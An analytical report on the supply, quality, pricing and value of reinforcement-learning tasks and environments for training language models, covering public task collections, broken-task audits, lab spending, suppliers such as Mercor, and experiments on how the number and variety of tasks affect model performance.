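A developer describing its supply needs to give at least three numbers. The number of environments shows how varied the settings are, and the number of distinct tasks shows how much work there is to practice on. The number of useful tasks, those that a particular model sometimes passes and sometimes fails, shows how much that model can still learn from. These numbers can differ widely, as in the hypothetical case of a lab that owns a copy of an office suite with 300 tasks, 100 code repositories with one bug each, and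 a program that generates lists of ten numbers to sort.

| | Environments | Distinct tasks | Useful to the current model | Useful to the next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 1 | 300 | 80 | 25 |
| Code repositories | 100 | 100 | 30 | 40 |
| Sorting program | 1 | Practically unlimited | Practically unlimited | 0 |

The repositories account for 98% of the environments but only a quarter of the office and code tasks. The next model learns more from the repositories than the current one does, because it occasionally fixes bugs that the current one can't. It learns much less from the office suite, and nothing from the sorting program, because it sorts ten numbers correctly every time. The lab therefore has fewer useful tasks, even though it has deleted none.

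Zeng and colleagues measure something close to the last two columns. Their "effective prompt ratio" is the share of problems on which a model's rollouts do not all get the same score. When they held a generator's difficulty fixed, the model either mastered its problems early or learned inefficiently. A generator can therefore produce unlimited problems without providing unlimited training.

### What developers have disclosed

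Prime Intellect's public exchange, the Environments Hub, has grown quickly. The company's *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025) reported more than 400 contributions after two months, and its *Introducing Lab* (2026) reported more than 1,000 from over 250 creators. The Hub accepts benchmarks as well as training environments, so these totals include some material meant only for testing.

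Some of the largest documented collections consist of software tasks mined from GitHub. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) started with 29.5 million pull requests. About 8.6 million included tests, and 806,000 of those were linked to a description of the problem. After further filtering, 41,349 could be run and had at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. The final collection has 32,079 tasks, about one for every 920 pull requests. Badertdinov and colleagues also released more than 120,000 tasks based on pull requests without a linked problem report, but they have less confidence in these tasks.

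In the same month, *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported 807,693 tasks from a similar starting point of 33.3 million pull requests. Most of the difference arose when the two teams tried to get old code running. Badertdinov and colleagues made one attempt per repository and succeeded with about a fifth of them, while Chen and colleagues, at Alibaba's Qwen team, succeeded with 75.9% of their main set of candidate changes. In a smaller test by Badertdinov and colleagues, making ten attempts instead of one raised the success rate from 27% to 63%. The number of mined tasks therefore depends heavily on the developer's effort, and the supply of tasks on GitHub had not run out.

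In *SWE-Next*, Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested code before and after 102,582 changes and kept the 2,308 changes that improved the test results without breaking anything. *daVinci-Env* (2026) describes a larger collection than SWE-rebench V2's main set, drawn from more than three times as many repositories. *ProgramGym* (2026) has far fewer tasks, but each one requires the model to reproduce a whole program, much like the replication training that Mechanize's founders proposed. On average, 404 test cases check each program.

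Some model developers also publish their totals. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, 50,275 search tasks, 5,908 code interpreter tasks and 4,417 general tasks. The general tasks run in 1,827 generated environments, an average of about 2.4 tasks per environment, which is far fewer than the hundreds that Barber and Denain consider possible for a copy of an office program. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) gives a task count and a verifier for each group of RL environments the company released.

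The largest totals are from November 2026. Reflection gathered several million tasks for its first open-weight model and cut them to nearly one million, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model with 2,201,439 tasks available in 147 environments.

| Date | Collection | Count | Domain | Origin of the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Prime Intellect | Over 400 environments | Mixed | Contributed |
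| December 2025 | *DeepSeek-V3.2* | 85,267 agent tasks | Search, code, general | Mined and generated |
| February 2026 | Prime Intellect | Over 1,000 environments | Mixed | Contributed |
| February 2026 | Chen and colleagues | 807,693 tasks, 52,960 repositories | Software | Mined |
| February 2026 | Badertdinov and colleagues | 32,079 tasks, 3,617 repositories | Software | Mined |
| March 2026 | *daVinci-Env* | 45,300 tasks, 12,800 repositories | Software | Mined |
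| March 2026 | Liang and colleagues | 2,308 tasks | Software | Mined |
| 2026 | Zeng and colleagues | 400 environments, unlimited problems | Reasoning | Handmade generators |
| October 2026 | *ProgramGym* | 1,648 tasks | Whole programs | Built from repositories |
| November 2026 | Cui and colleagues | 18,257 tasks, 90 repositories | Hardware | Mined, with generated tests |
| November 2026 | *Beam Model Technical Report* | Nearly 1 million tasks | Mixed | Mined, bought and generated |
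| November 2026 | *Avalon-M1* | 2,201,439 tasks, 147 environments | Mixed | In-house and public collections |

Adding these rows together could count the same GitHub bug more than once, because Beam and Avalon-M1 both drew on SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-rebench V2. Large totals can also hide repetition. In Cui and colleagues' collection, three of the 90 repositories supply 35% of the tasks. The distribution would have been more lopsided if they had not set aside Zephyr, an operating system for small devices, which had 10,170 candidate changes.

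The totals look less impressive when converted to human working time. Mechanize's founders thought large-scale RL would need 10,000 years of nonstop work. Chen and colleagues' tasks would supply that much only if each took a person about 109 hours. If they average two hours, which may be generous given that the median change in SWE-rebench V2 affects 34 lines, the whole collection amounts to about 180 years. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that nearly a million short tasks can still be a small supply for a lab that wants to train models on projects lasting weeks.

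By contrast, Avalon-M1 trained on only 30,509 distinct tasks, or 1.4% of those available. Its curriculum favored tasks on which the model was making progress, so some of the unused tasks may have been too easy or too hard. The run may also have ended before the model got to most of the useful tasks, in which case the number of tasks did not limit its training.

### How a supply runs down

The number of useful tasks changes during training even if nobody builds anything. For a given model, it follows simple bookkeeping:

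$$U_{\text{end}} = U_{\text{start}} + N + H - M - B$$

$U$ is the number of useful tasks, $N$ is the number of useful new ones, and $H$ is the number that were once too hard but that the model now sometimes solves. $M$ is the number the model has mastered, and $B$ is the number developers lose because the answer leaked or the task broke.

A model can quickly use up training tasks by learning to solve them. Beam reliably solved about 10% of its competitive programming problems at the start of training and about 70% by the end. Reflection also generated search questions that were useful early in development but "largely too easy" by the end. It introduced a harder set of software tasks 83% of the way through the training run.

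The number of tasks that count as useful depends partly on how the developer tests them. Cui and colleagues had a model attempt each candidate up to four times and kept the tasks it solved once or twice. They also kept tasks it never solved if a stronger model could solve them. This left 26% of the candidates. But four attempts give only a rough estimate of the pass rate. If the model passes a task half the time, which is ideal for training, there is a 31% chance that it will pass three or four times and the task will be discarded as too easy. They also screened the tasks with a different model from the one they later trained. The true number of useful tasks could therefore be considerably higher than the 2,163 they kept.

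Leaks are harder to count. Reflection dropped search questions that a model could answer without searching, because the model had probably memorized the answers from the web, and blocked pages that contained both a question and its answer. It also compared short runs of characters to look for training tasks that overlapped with its benchmarks. This finds copies and light edits but can miss paraphrases and translations. A code repository's history may include the fix, so Cui and colleagues delete the original history from each container.

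Tasks can also become unusable over time. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) reports that 31 of SWE-Gym's 2,438 tasks were unusable because their containers were no longer available. It also excludes research questions whose answers had gone out of date or whose evidence was no longer online. Containers protect software tasks from most outside changes, but Badertdinov and colleagues expect to need periodic rebuilds because some tasks still rely on external packages or websites.

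Developers can replenish the supply of tasks as a model improves. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek collected coding sessions from employees and outside partners and kept those that were highly complex or on which the model did poorly. It also turned employees' reports of other failures into tasks. This method automatically selects work the model has not mastered, but DeepSeek still has to build a container and tests for each coding task. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes adding recent collections to its RL data and checking how the model scored on them before training began.

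### How many tasks are broken

No public audit covers the industry as a whole, but several teams report how many tasks failed a particular check.

| Material checked | Number checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench V2, runnable tasks | 41,349 | 20% removed for unclear descriptions |
| SWE-rebench V2, remaining tasks | 33,049 | 2.9% removed because test results varied between runs |
| Sample of tasks written from pull requests | 509 | 23% revealed some detail of the solution, and 2.4% revealed it outright |
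| Hardware task descriptions from Cui and colleagues | 18,080 | 51.7% needed revision |
| SWE-Gym, as reused in 2026 | 2,438 | 1.3% had no available container |
| SWE-EVO, a benchmark | 48 | 4.2% failed validation |

The SWE-EVO figure comes from *MemTrace* (2026), which left two tasks out of its scores for this reason. The percentages measure different faults, so they can't be averaged. The SWE-rebench V2 percentages are the most informative because they apply to a large collection that had already passed a test of whether the code ran. Together, the two checks removed 22% of that collection.

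The true share of flawed tasks is probably higher. Badertdinov and colleagues tested their clarity check on bug reports that people had already rated. With one model as the judge, 83% of the reports it flagged were unclear, but it flagged only 10% of the unclear ones. The full pipeline used three models and rejected a task if any of them flagged it, which should catch more, but many unclear tasks must still have got through.

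Some of the remaining tasks have subtler problems. The tests may require a function name that isn't in the description, or the description may rely on a web page that the model can't open. Badertdinov and colleagues had a model label such cases, then compared labeled and clean tasks of similar size and in similar languages. With three attempts per task, five leading models of the time solved 26% to 34% of the clean tasks but only 4% to 8% of the labeled ones. The comparison may exaggerate the effect, because the team designed the labels after studying how these models failed. Even so, a low pass rate on such a collection often indicates flawed tasks rather than hard ones.

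Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks in their collection have ambiguous descriptions, containers that don't match the stated requirements, or misaligned tests. They built a model-based judge to find these faults, and it agreed with human labels 79% of the time. The collection is 38 times larger than the original SWE-rebench and, by the judge's estimate, about as good. Given its error rate, the judge is better suited to comparing two collections than to assessing any single task.

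Science questions can be flawed too. Reflection found some that gave 3.5 m/s as the answer without stating the required precision, so its model-based verifier sometimes accepted 3.51 and sometimes didn't. The answers to others depended on whether the solver used 9.8 or 9.81 for gravity. Reflection rewrote such questions to specify the units, precision and constants. It also discarded math and science questions on which a strong model did worse than a weak one, because the stored answer was probably wrong.

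The hardest tasks are the most difficult to audit. Reflection discarded command-line tasks that a strong model failed on all of a set number of attempts, though it conceded that this did not prove them impossible. Some were presumably sound and would have become useful later. A developer of a smaller model can check its hard tasks with a stronger model, as Cui and colleagues did. A lab with the strongest model doesn't have that option, so it has to pay a person to solve the task or trust the task's author. The leading labs are therefore likely to spend the most effort on broken tasks, since they need tasks that their models almost never solve.

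### What remains hidden

The leading closed labs publish almost no counts of their training tasks. Barber and Denain cite confidentiality as one reason for labs to build environments themselves, because an outside supplier learns what the lab is training its models to do. Suppliers also sell some tasks exclusively to one customer, and those tasks may not appear in any public collection.

Reflection disclosed that it had assembled nearly a million screened tasks for its first open-weight model, partly by buying them, so the largest labs could presumably assemble at least as many. The total gives little indication of how many of those tasks would still be useful to a stronger model, or how many involve long projects and office work, for which public counts are much scarcer than for code, math and search.

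A lab could answer most of these questions without revealing its tasks. For each kind of work, it would need to publish the number of environments and distinct tasks, the typical time a person takes to complete a task, and the share found to be broken when people check a random sample. It would also need to report the effective prompt ratio at the start and end of a training run, the number of rollouts per task (which affects that ratio), how many tasks it added and dropped during the run, and how often it reused the rest.

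If tasks were scarce, the ratio would fall and the lab would reuse tasks more, even as it tried to add new ones. Computing power would be the more likely limit if runs regularly ended with many useful tasks unused.

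## What labs pay and who does the building

Labs say little about how many tasks they own, but their suppliers and investors are fairly open about what labs pay. If good tasks are scarce, labs should be bidding up the price. Public figures show that spending has grown very fast, but it is much harder to tell from them whether a task of a given quality costs more than it did a year ago.

### The price of a task

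The most detailed price information comes from Barber and Denain's interviews with 18 contributors, half by call and half in writing, published in January 2026. Several contributors put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000. A price of $20,000 came up for especially complex software engineering, and one founder called it "rare but possible".

Labs also pay for the software that a model works in. Kourabi and Patel report a price of about $20,000 for a copy of a website, while one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned around $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as the chat program Slack. Spread over 300 tasks, the $20,000 copy adds about $67 to the cost of each task, and the $300,000 copy adds $1,000, which may be more than the lab pays for the task itself. OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies, but even 500 of them at $20,000 each would cost only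 $10 million, a small part of a billion-dollar budget.

Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. A seller who could otherwise sell the same work to four or five labs would have to charge about that much to earn the same revenue, so the premium isn't evidence that tasks are scarce. It also makes the price range harder to interpret, because a task that sells for $500 to each of several labs might cost $2,000 to $2,500 if one lab buys it exclusively.

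It is hard to say whether prices reached the few thousand dollars per task that Mechanize's founders forecast for about August 2026 without a survey from after January. Mechanize's advertised salary comes to about $6,000 per task, which suggests prices above the January range. It could cover that by selling each task to four labs at $1,500 each. But Kourabi and Patel report that most companies of this type sign exclusive contracts, in which case one lab would have to pay the full amount.

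Prices may also reveal how much labs think quality is worth. Suppose again that a task's value grows as $q^{\alpha}$ with the amount $q$ that the lab pays for it, and that training on it costs $c$. A lab that spends its budget optimally then chooses a price for which

$$\alpha = \frac{q}{q+c}$$

If $c$ is $2,400, as Mechanize estimates, a price of $200 implies an $\alpha$ of about 0.08, and a price of $2,000 implies about 0.45. Doubling the spending on a task would make it about 5% more valuable at the lower price and about 37% more valuable at the higher one. That range is too wide to confirm or refute Mechanize's assumption of steep returns to quality. The calculation also assumes that labs can buy as much quality as they want, which is the point in dispute.

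### Total spending

The best-known spending figure is the $1 billion that Anthropic executives had discussed spending on environments over a year, according to *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Developing AI 'Co-Workers'*, a September 2025 article on the technology news site The Information. The investor Wing VC estimates in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that Anthropic's actual spending is on the order of tens of millions of dollars a year, and expects it to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even $90 million growing fivefold would reach only $450 million. Part of the gap may exist because Wing VC counts only suppliers that focus on coding and computer use.

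OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments combined in 2025 and $8 billion by 2030, according to ForkLog's *Office AI*, which summarizes The Information's reporting. The six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling firms, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. That figure covers far more than environments, and Forbes got it from two entrepreneurs who said they heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance.

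These sums are small compared with what labs spend on computing. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If its spending rose smoothly at that fourfold annual rate, it spent about $26 billion in the year to September 2026.

| Spending on data | Spending for comparison | Ratio |
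|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: $1 billion discussed for environments, from September 2025 | OpenAI's research computing in 2026: $19 billion | 5% |
| The same | Anthropic's computing over about the same year: $26 billion | 4% |
| OpenAI: $1 billion for experts and environments in 2025 | OpenAI's research computing in 2025: about $9.5 billion | 11% |
| Anthropic: tens of millions of dollars for environments (Wing VC) | Anthropic's total spending in 2025: perhaps $6 billion | Under 2% |

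The third row is the most useful because both amounts are for the same company and year. However, the $1 billion includes expert work unrelated to environments. The second row understates the ratio to training costs, since Anthropic also uses its computers to serve customers.

OpenAI's plan implies that the ratio will fall. Spending would grow about 52% a year to go from $1 billion to $8 billion in five years, while You estimates that OpenAI's computing budget has recently tripled each year. Mechanize's founders, by contrast, expected spending on tasks to keep pace with computing costs. The plan dates from 2025, and OpenAI may well have changed it since.

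In the September 2025 essay for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt suggested that a lab might reasonably spend 5% of its budget on environments, which would be $1.5 billion for OpenAI and $300 million for Anthropic based on his estimates of their 2025 spending. He calculated that $1 billion would pay for 10 million environments at $100 each, 1 million at $1,000 or 100,000 at $10,000. (Greenblatt's "environments" are roughly what others call tasks.) At $100, each would get about an hour of a decent software engineer's time, but he expected builders to work in batches, producing many similar tasks with the same labor.

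Greenblatt also thought it could be reasonable to spend within a factor of ten as much on building a task as on training with it. He estimated the computing cost of training on a hard software task at $10 to $1,000, assuming 100 to 1,000 rollouts at 10 cents to $1 each. Mechanize's $480 for a single training run falls within that range, although Mechanize assumed only 64 rollouts, at $7.50 each.

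The workforce and money needed depend heavily on how long each task takes to build. If a lab pays $1,000 per task and two-thirds goes to an expert who earns $75 an hour, the expert can spend about nine hours on each task. A million tasks would then occupy about 4,400 people full-time for a year. If each task instead takes an engineer a week, as Mechanize reports for its own work, a million tasks would occupy about 20,000 engineers for a year and cost $6 billion in salaries alone.

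### Labs, startups and software companies

Labs do some of the building themselves. According to Kourabi and Patel, xAI has advertised for "AI tutors" since it launched, and OpenAI is assembling its own team to rely less on outside data firms. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" recently. A lab that employs its own experts avoids paying a supplier's margin, and it probably already has the best experts for AI research tasks. But it can't easily hire several thousand people for a two-month project and then let them go.

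Very small companies do much of the specialist work. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 startups selling environments in January 2026, nearly all with fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers. Anthropic was often a startup's first customer and was working with more than a dozen of them. Kourabi and Patel think it wants many competing suppliers so that environments become a commodity and some get cheaper. Managing so many suppliers takes work, which is probably why Anthropic makes them build on particular software frameworks. OpenAI bought from fewer companies but spent more on data overall, while at Google DeepMind individual research teams did much of the buying.

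Some of these startups grew very quickly. Fleet, which sells copies of popular applications, went from $1 million in annualized revenue late one year to more than $60 million the next year. It calculates that figure by multiplying its latest quarter's revenue by four, so the quarter brought in more than $15 million. Fleet was in talks to raise money at a valuation of around $750 million, according to The Information.

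Software companies are well placed to build environments around their own products because they know how those products behave in unusual cases and how customers use them. Barber and Denain describe a wave of partnerships between these companies and labs, such as Anthropic's with Benchling, which makes software for biologists. The terms are mostly unknown. Google doesn't need a partner for spreadsheets, email or maps. It has also made Gmail harder to scrape, which hinders anyone who wants to build a copy.

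Code is the one area with clear signs of a raw material shortage. Kourabi and Patel believe buyers are acquiring defunct startups for their private code repositories, which can supply tasks that no other lab has.

### Mercor

Companies that recruit experts by the thousand receive much more money than the environment startups do. The best documented is Mercor, which three friends in their early twenties founded in 2023 to place Indian engineers with American startups. *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026), a Chinese profile of the company, reports that their first client paid $500 a week and that about 70% of this went to the engineer. Mercor then recruited more than a thousand engineers for Scale AI, then a leading supplier of data to the labs. After some of the engineers complained about payment and management, Mercor began selling to the labs directly. Scale later lost much of its business with other labs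 when Meta took a large stake in it, because those labs did not want Meta to see what data they were buying.

Most published figures on Mercor's revenue trace back to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, from July 2026. According to the documents, Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $360 million for that year. About 91% of the half-year total, or $559 million, came from companies that develop AI models. Mercor has told investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

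Gross revenue counts everything that customers pay, but Mercor passes about two-thirds of it on to contractors, which leaves roughly $205 million for the half-year. Its gross margin was about 27% for 2025 and 33% for the second quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report. Mercor showed investors forecasts of gross revenue reaching nearly $69 billion in 2030, with less than a third of it from model developers.

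None of these figures covers environments alone, because Mercor also sells expert-written answers, scoring rubrics and evaluations. Nvidia, for example, paid Mercor tens of millions of dollars in one quarter for data from experts in law, finance and science, according to 智通财经's *数据标注商Mercor估值飙升至200亿美元 英伟达(NVDA.US)或参投以加码开源AI* (2026). Nvidia also has its own data team and still relied heavily on AI-generated data to train its models.

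Mercor moved further into environments in July 2026 by buying Deeptune, a New York startup that Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, had backed (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). Deeptune's team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications, according to Foody (2026) in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*. Mercor can now sell the simulated software along with the services of experts who write tasks for it.

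In November, Foody announced that Mercor had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, double its valuation in October 2025. The investors included Nvidia, Salesforce and Zoom. At least one of them is also a customer, and labs pay to have Salesforce's software copied. Part of the money went to employees who were selling shares, but Mercor has not said how much (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*).

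Foody put Mercor's annualized revenue above $2 billion in June, and the research firm Sacra estimates $3 billion for the end of October. Annualized figures extrapolate from a short period, so they are not comparable with the $614 million that Mercor took in over six months. Revenue this concentrated can also disappear quickly. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July. Mercor has been looking for customers elsewhere and plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 to win clients, including Chinese model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

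### Contractors' work and pay

APEX-SWE is a benchmark that Mercor built with the coding company Cognition. According to 周, an engineer creating one of its troubleshooting tasks writes 500 to 1,000 lines of ordinary system logs and hides among them 10 to 20 lines that show symptoms of a fault. The engineer also prepares chat messages, a monitoring system, a container and a reference repair. On some Mercor projects, one contractor writes each task and another approves it, sends it back for changes or rejects it.

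Pay varies widely. Mercor advertised $70 to $80 an hour for lawyers with at least two years of practice in China, for a project lasting about two months and requiring at least 20 hours a week. Applicants had to pass two interviews with an AI system and a paid trial. At Labelbox, which supplies specialists to OpenAI and others, about 20% of contractors earned more than $90 an hour in 2025 and nearly 10% earned more than $120, according to ForkLog.

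Less specialized work pays much less, and projects can end without much warning. In November 2025 Mercor stopped a project code-named Musen. The project involved short videos for Meta, and its chat channel at one point had more than 5,000 people. Contractors told Forbes they had earned $21 an hour and then received invitations to another project at $16. A Mercor spokesperson called the reporting inaccurate, and Foody later said the company had told recruits the project was temporary.

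In May 2026, Mercor reported paying more than $14 million a week to more than 30,000 active contractors, or about $470 each. That equals a little over six hours of work at $75 an hour, or about 29 hours at $16. The average contractor therefore either works few hours or earns far less than the lawyers in the advertisement. Some hourly projects use software that takes periodic screenshots to check the time worked, and Mercor's policy requires a person to review them before the company deducts any hours. Contractors on code-named projects may never officially learn which lab they are working for.

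### Scarcity or growing demand

High spending can result from scarce tasks, from growing demand or from both. What separates them is how readily builders produce more when the price rises. If a 1% higher price brings out $\varepsilon$% more tasks of the same quality, then growth in demand that multiplies total spending by $S$ multiplies the price by

$$S^{1/(1+\varepsilon)}$$

Suppose spending rises fivefold. If builders can't produce any more tasks ($\varepsilon = 0$), the price also rises fivefold. It rises about 2.2-fold if $\varepsilon$ is 1, and about 1.4-fold if $\varepsilon$ is 4.

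Fleet's growth and the number of startups in the business both suggest that the supply of environments in general responds strongly to demand. Fleet's revenue rose about sixtyfold, and nobody has reported prices rising by anything like that, so it must have sold far more. There could still be a shortage of good tasks, because new suppliers may be adding mostly mediocre ones. One founder told Barber and Denain that revenue depended only on how fast the company could produce good tasks, which amounts to a low $\varepsilon$ for high-quality work.

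The evidence from wages differs by type of worker. Labelbox expected top experts to earn $150 to $250 an hour within 18 months, which would suggest a shortage if it happens, though Labelbox makes money by supplying such experts. The invitation to move from $21 to $16 an hour suggests that general contractors were easy to find. Mercor's rising gross margin means contractors got a smaller share of each dollar labs paid, whereas we would expect their share to rise if experts as a whole were the scarce input. The change fits better with the view of Barber and Denain's interviewees that organizing the work and checking its quality are the hard parts, although Mercor may simply have started selling more higher-margin products.

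A series of task prices over time would be better evidence, but it would have to hold quality constant. One way is to track the price of a fixed product, such as a copy of Slack with 300 tasks. That price could fall as coding agents do more of the building, even while labs badly need harder tasks. The other way is to track the price of a sound task that the best current model passes about 5% of the time. If that price rose faster than the hours needed to build such a task, that would be good evidence of scarcity. Labs and their suppliers have the records to calculate both series but have not published either.

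## Whether more tasks and environments make better models

Prices show what labs will pay for a task, but not how much the task improves a model. Researchers can measure the improvement by training models with the same computing power but different numbers of tasks or environments, then testing them on problems they haven't seen. If the supply of tasks or environments limits training, the models trained on more of them should do better.

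Published experiments seem to disagree about whether more tasks and environments make better models. One team trained a model on a single math problem, and it improved about as much as a copy trained on 1,209 problems. Another team found that models kept improving as the number of environments rose from 1 to 256. Much of the conflict disappears once we separate the effects of the number of tasks, the variety of environments, and how well the difficulty suits the model.

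### Quantity, variety and difficulty

A training run with a fixed budget can afford only so many rollouts:

$$R = T \times k \times G$$

Here $T$ is the number of distinct tasks, $k$ is the number of times the model visits each one, and $G$ is the number of rollouts per visit. If $R$ is fixed, a lab that doubles $T$ has to halve $k$ or $G$. Adding tasks therefore helps only if a new task improves the model more than another visit to an old one.

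A large $T$ doesn't guarantee variety, because a program that generates sorting problems can supply a million tasks that all require sorting. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026), a position paper, defines an environment as a set of executable rules, so another list to sort is only a new task, while Sudoku is a new environment. The paper argues that agents won't learn to handle unfamiliar settings unless developers add environments as well as tasks.

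Counts of tasks and environments also don't show whether the difficulty suits the model.

### One problem instead of a thousand

The best-known evidence against the need for more tasks comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They used RL to train copies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter math model from Alibaba, on different numbers of problems. The table gives the average score on six math benchmarks.

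| Training problems | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 17.6% |
| 1 (the better of two examples) | 35.7% |
| 2 | 36.6% |
| 1,209 | 35.9% |
| 7,500 | 36.7% |

The other single example, which reached 35.0%, asks for the wind speed that would produce a given pressure on a sail. The untrained model could already do nearly all of it and usually went wrong only at the final cube root. Each training step used 1,024 attempts at this one problem, so a run of 2,000 steps used about two million. The same number of attempts spread over 1,209 problems would be about 1,700 each, so using one problem reduced the number of tasks needed but not the computing power.

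The model was solving its only training problem almost every time before step 100, but its test scores kept rising for more than a thousand steps. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a term in the training objective that encourages varied output. That term causes an occasional wrong answer, so a group of rollouts can still contain both right and wrong answers.

Much of the improvement came from the format of the answers rather than better math. The untrained model often repeated itself at the end of an answer and never gave a final result that the scoring program could find. When Wang and colleagues rewarded it for giving any readable answer to the sail problem, right or wrong, its average rose to 29.2%. That increase was two-thirds of the gain from rewarding correct answers. Format also accounts for about 60% of the gain from the 1,209 problems. That leaves only about seven points of improvement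 on the benchmarks where a larger problem set could have made a difference.

The 7-billion-parameter version of the model provides even clearer evidence that the ability existed before training. Without any training, its average rose from 22.4% to 37.4% when the prompt included the sail problem and a solution the model had written. RL on the same problem raised it to 40.2%.

Training on one problem was less helpful for a model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. That model gained 6.9 points from one problem, 9.4 from four and 10.5 from sixteen, and training on one problem began to make it worse after about 100 steps. Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 1.5 points from one problem, but it gained only 2.3 from all 1,209.

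### Repeating a small set

Less extreme experiments also suggest that math problems can be reused many times. Tan and colleagues kept the total number of problems shown to the model constant and varied how many were different. For instance, a total of 50,000 could be 50,000 problems shown once or 2,000 problems shown 25 times each. They found that 25 repetitions did no significant harm, but at 100 the model clearly overfitted. In *Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement* (2026), training sets of different sizes led to similar accuracy on two math benchmarks, and only a set of eight problems did worse.

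More rollouts can also make up for fewer problems. Tan and colleagues tried 4, 8, 16 and 32 rollouts per problem on 7-billion-parameter models, and the models learned the most from each distinct problem with 32. Extra rollouts use more computing power, so the best number depended on how much was available.

Although these results show that more math problems add little to math scores, models may still need training on other subjects. In the same experiments, training on math improved results on other math tests, barely changed results in code and science, and made some of the larger models worse at logic puzzles. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on a single geometry problem raised a small model's score on a set of easy science questions from 48.0% to 55.8%, while training on the 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2%. Both teams trained only on math, so their results don't show how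 often a lab could reuse a set of office or software tasks.

### Rewards that carry no information

Some models improve even when the reward has nothing to do with the answer. In a 2025 experiment described in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 improved little or got worse with random rewards. Qwen's gain also largely vanished on the 2025 AIME exam, which is newer than the Qwen model.

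Researchers have proposed several explanations. One is that GRPO's clipping rule amplifies habits the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of computer code. Another is that the model had already seen the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops this idea, hypothesizing that random or wrong rewards push the model to retrieve stored answers instead of working them out. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's output is. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the experiments used different prompts, clipping rules and models.

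Contamination can't be the full explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training a version of OLMo-2 with coin-toss rewards on prompts that contained no math problem, only an instruction to solve one followed by random tokens. The model's accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% within 500 steps, even though it had no usable tasks to train on. Presumably, the instruction prompted useful behavior that some of the random updates then reinforced. The outcome was very different when the prompts contained only the random tokens.

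Correct answers still matter. When Wang and colleagues assigned wrong answers to 60% of their 1,209 problems, the small model's average fell by only 1.3 points. But when 90% of the answers were wrong, the average fell to 31.2%, lower than after training on a single problem with a correct answer.

Higher scores on an old math benchmark are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned from its tasks. Newly generated test problems are more reliable because the model can't have memorized their answers.

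### More kinds of environment

Zeng and colleagues ran the cleanest published test of task variety. They set aside 50 of their 400 problem generators and drew 50 new problems from each for testing. They trained models on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the remaining generators. The smallest collection contained only multiplication, the next added division, sorting and a number game, and each larger one included all the smaller ones. They did this with one model of 7 billion parameters and three of 1.5 billion, using the same training setup for each collection. Training runs typically took 350 to 1,500 hours on H100 chips.

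All four models did better on the unseen environments as the collection grew. The number of problems can't explain this, because the multiplication program alone can generate an unlimited supply. This is a fairly easy test of generalization, though, because the same team wrote the training and test environments, and all of them are puzzles with short written answers. The result therefore gives little evidence about whether training on puzzles helps with office work.

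In *SCALER*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) converted programming-contest problems into 2,739 environments and trained models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 8, 64, 512 or all of them, with the same budget each time. Average scores on five established benchmarks rose with the number of environments. But increasing that number more than 300-fold added at most about six points for the smaller model and about two for the larger one.

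They also compared their environments with other training material under similar budgets:

| Training material | Distinct problems | 1.7-billion-parameter model | 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 25.7% | 35.9% |
| MATH | 7,500 | 38.9% | 52.0% |
| DeepMath | 103,000 | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| Environments from Zeng and colleagues | Unlimited | 37.8% | 53.5% |
| Environments from Xu and colleagues | Unlimited | 40.2% | 54.3% |

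DeepMath has almost 14 times as many problems as MATH, but training on it had no consistent advantage. A run of 1,200 steps with 64 problems per step, as in Xu and colleagues' own training, uses about 77,000 problems, counting repeats. That is ten passes over MATH and less than one over DeepMath, so in a run of this length, most of DeepMath's extra problems could only replace repeats of MATH problems.

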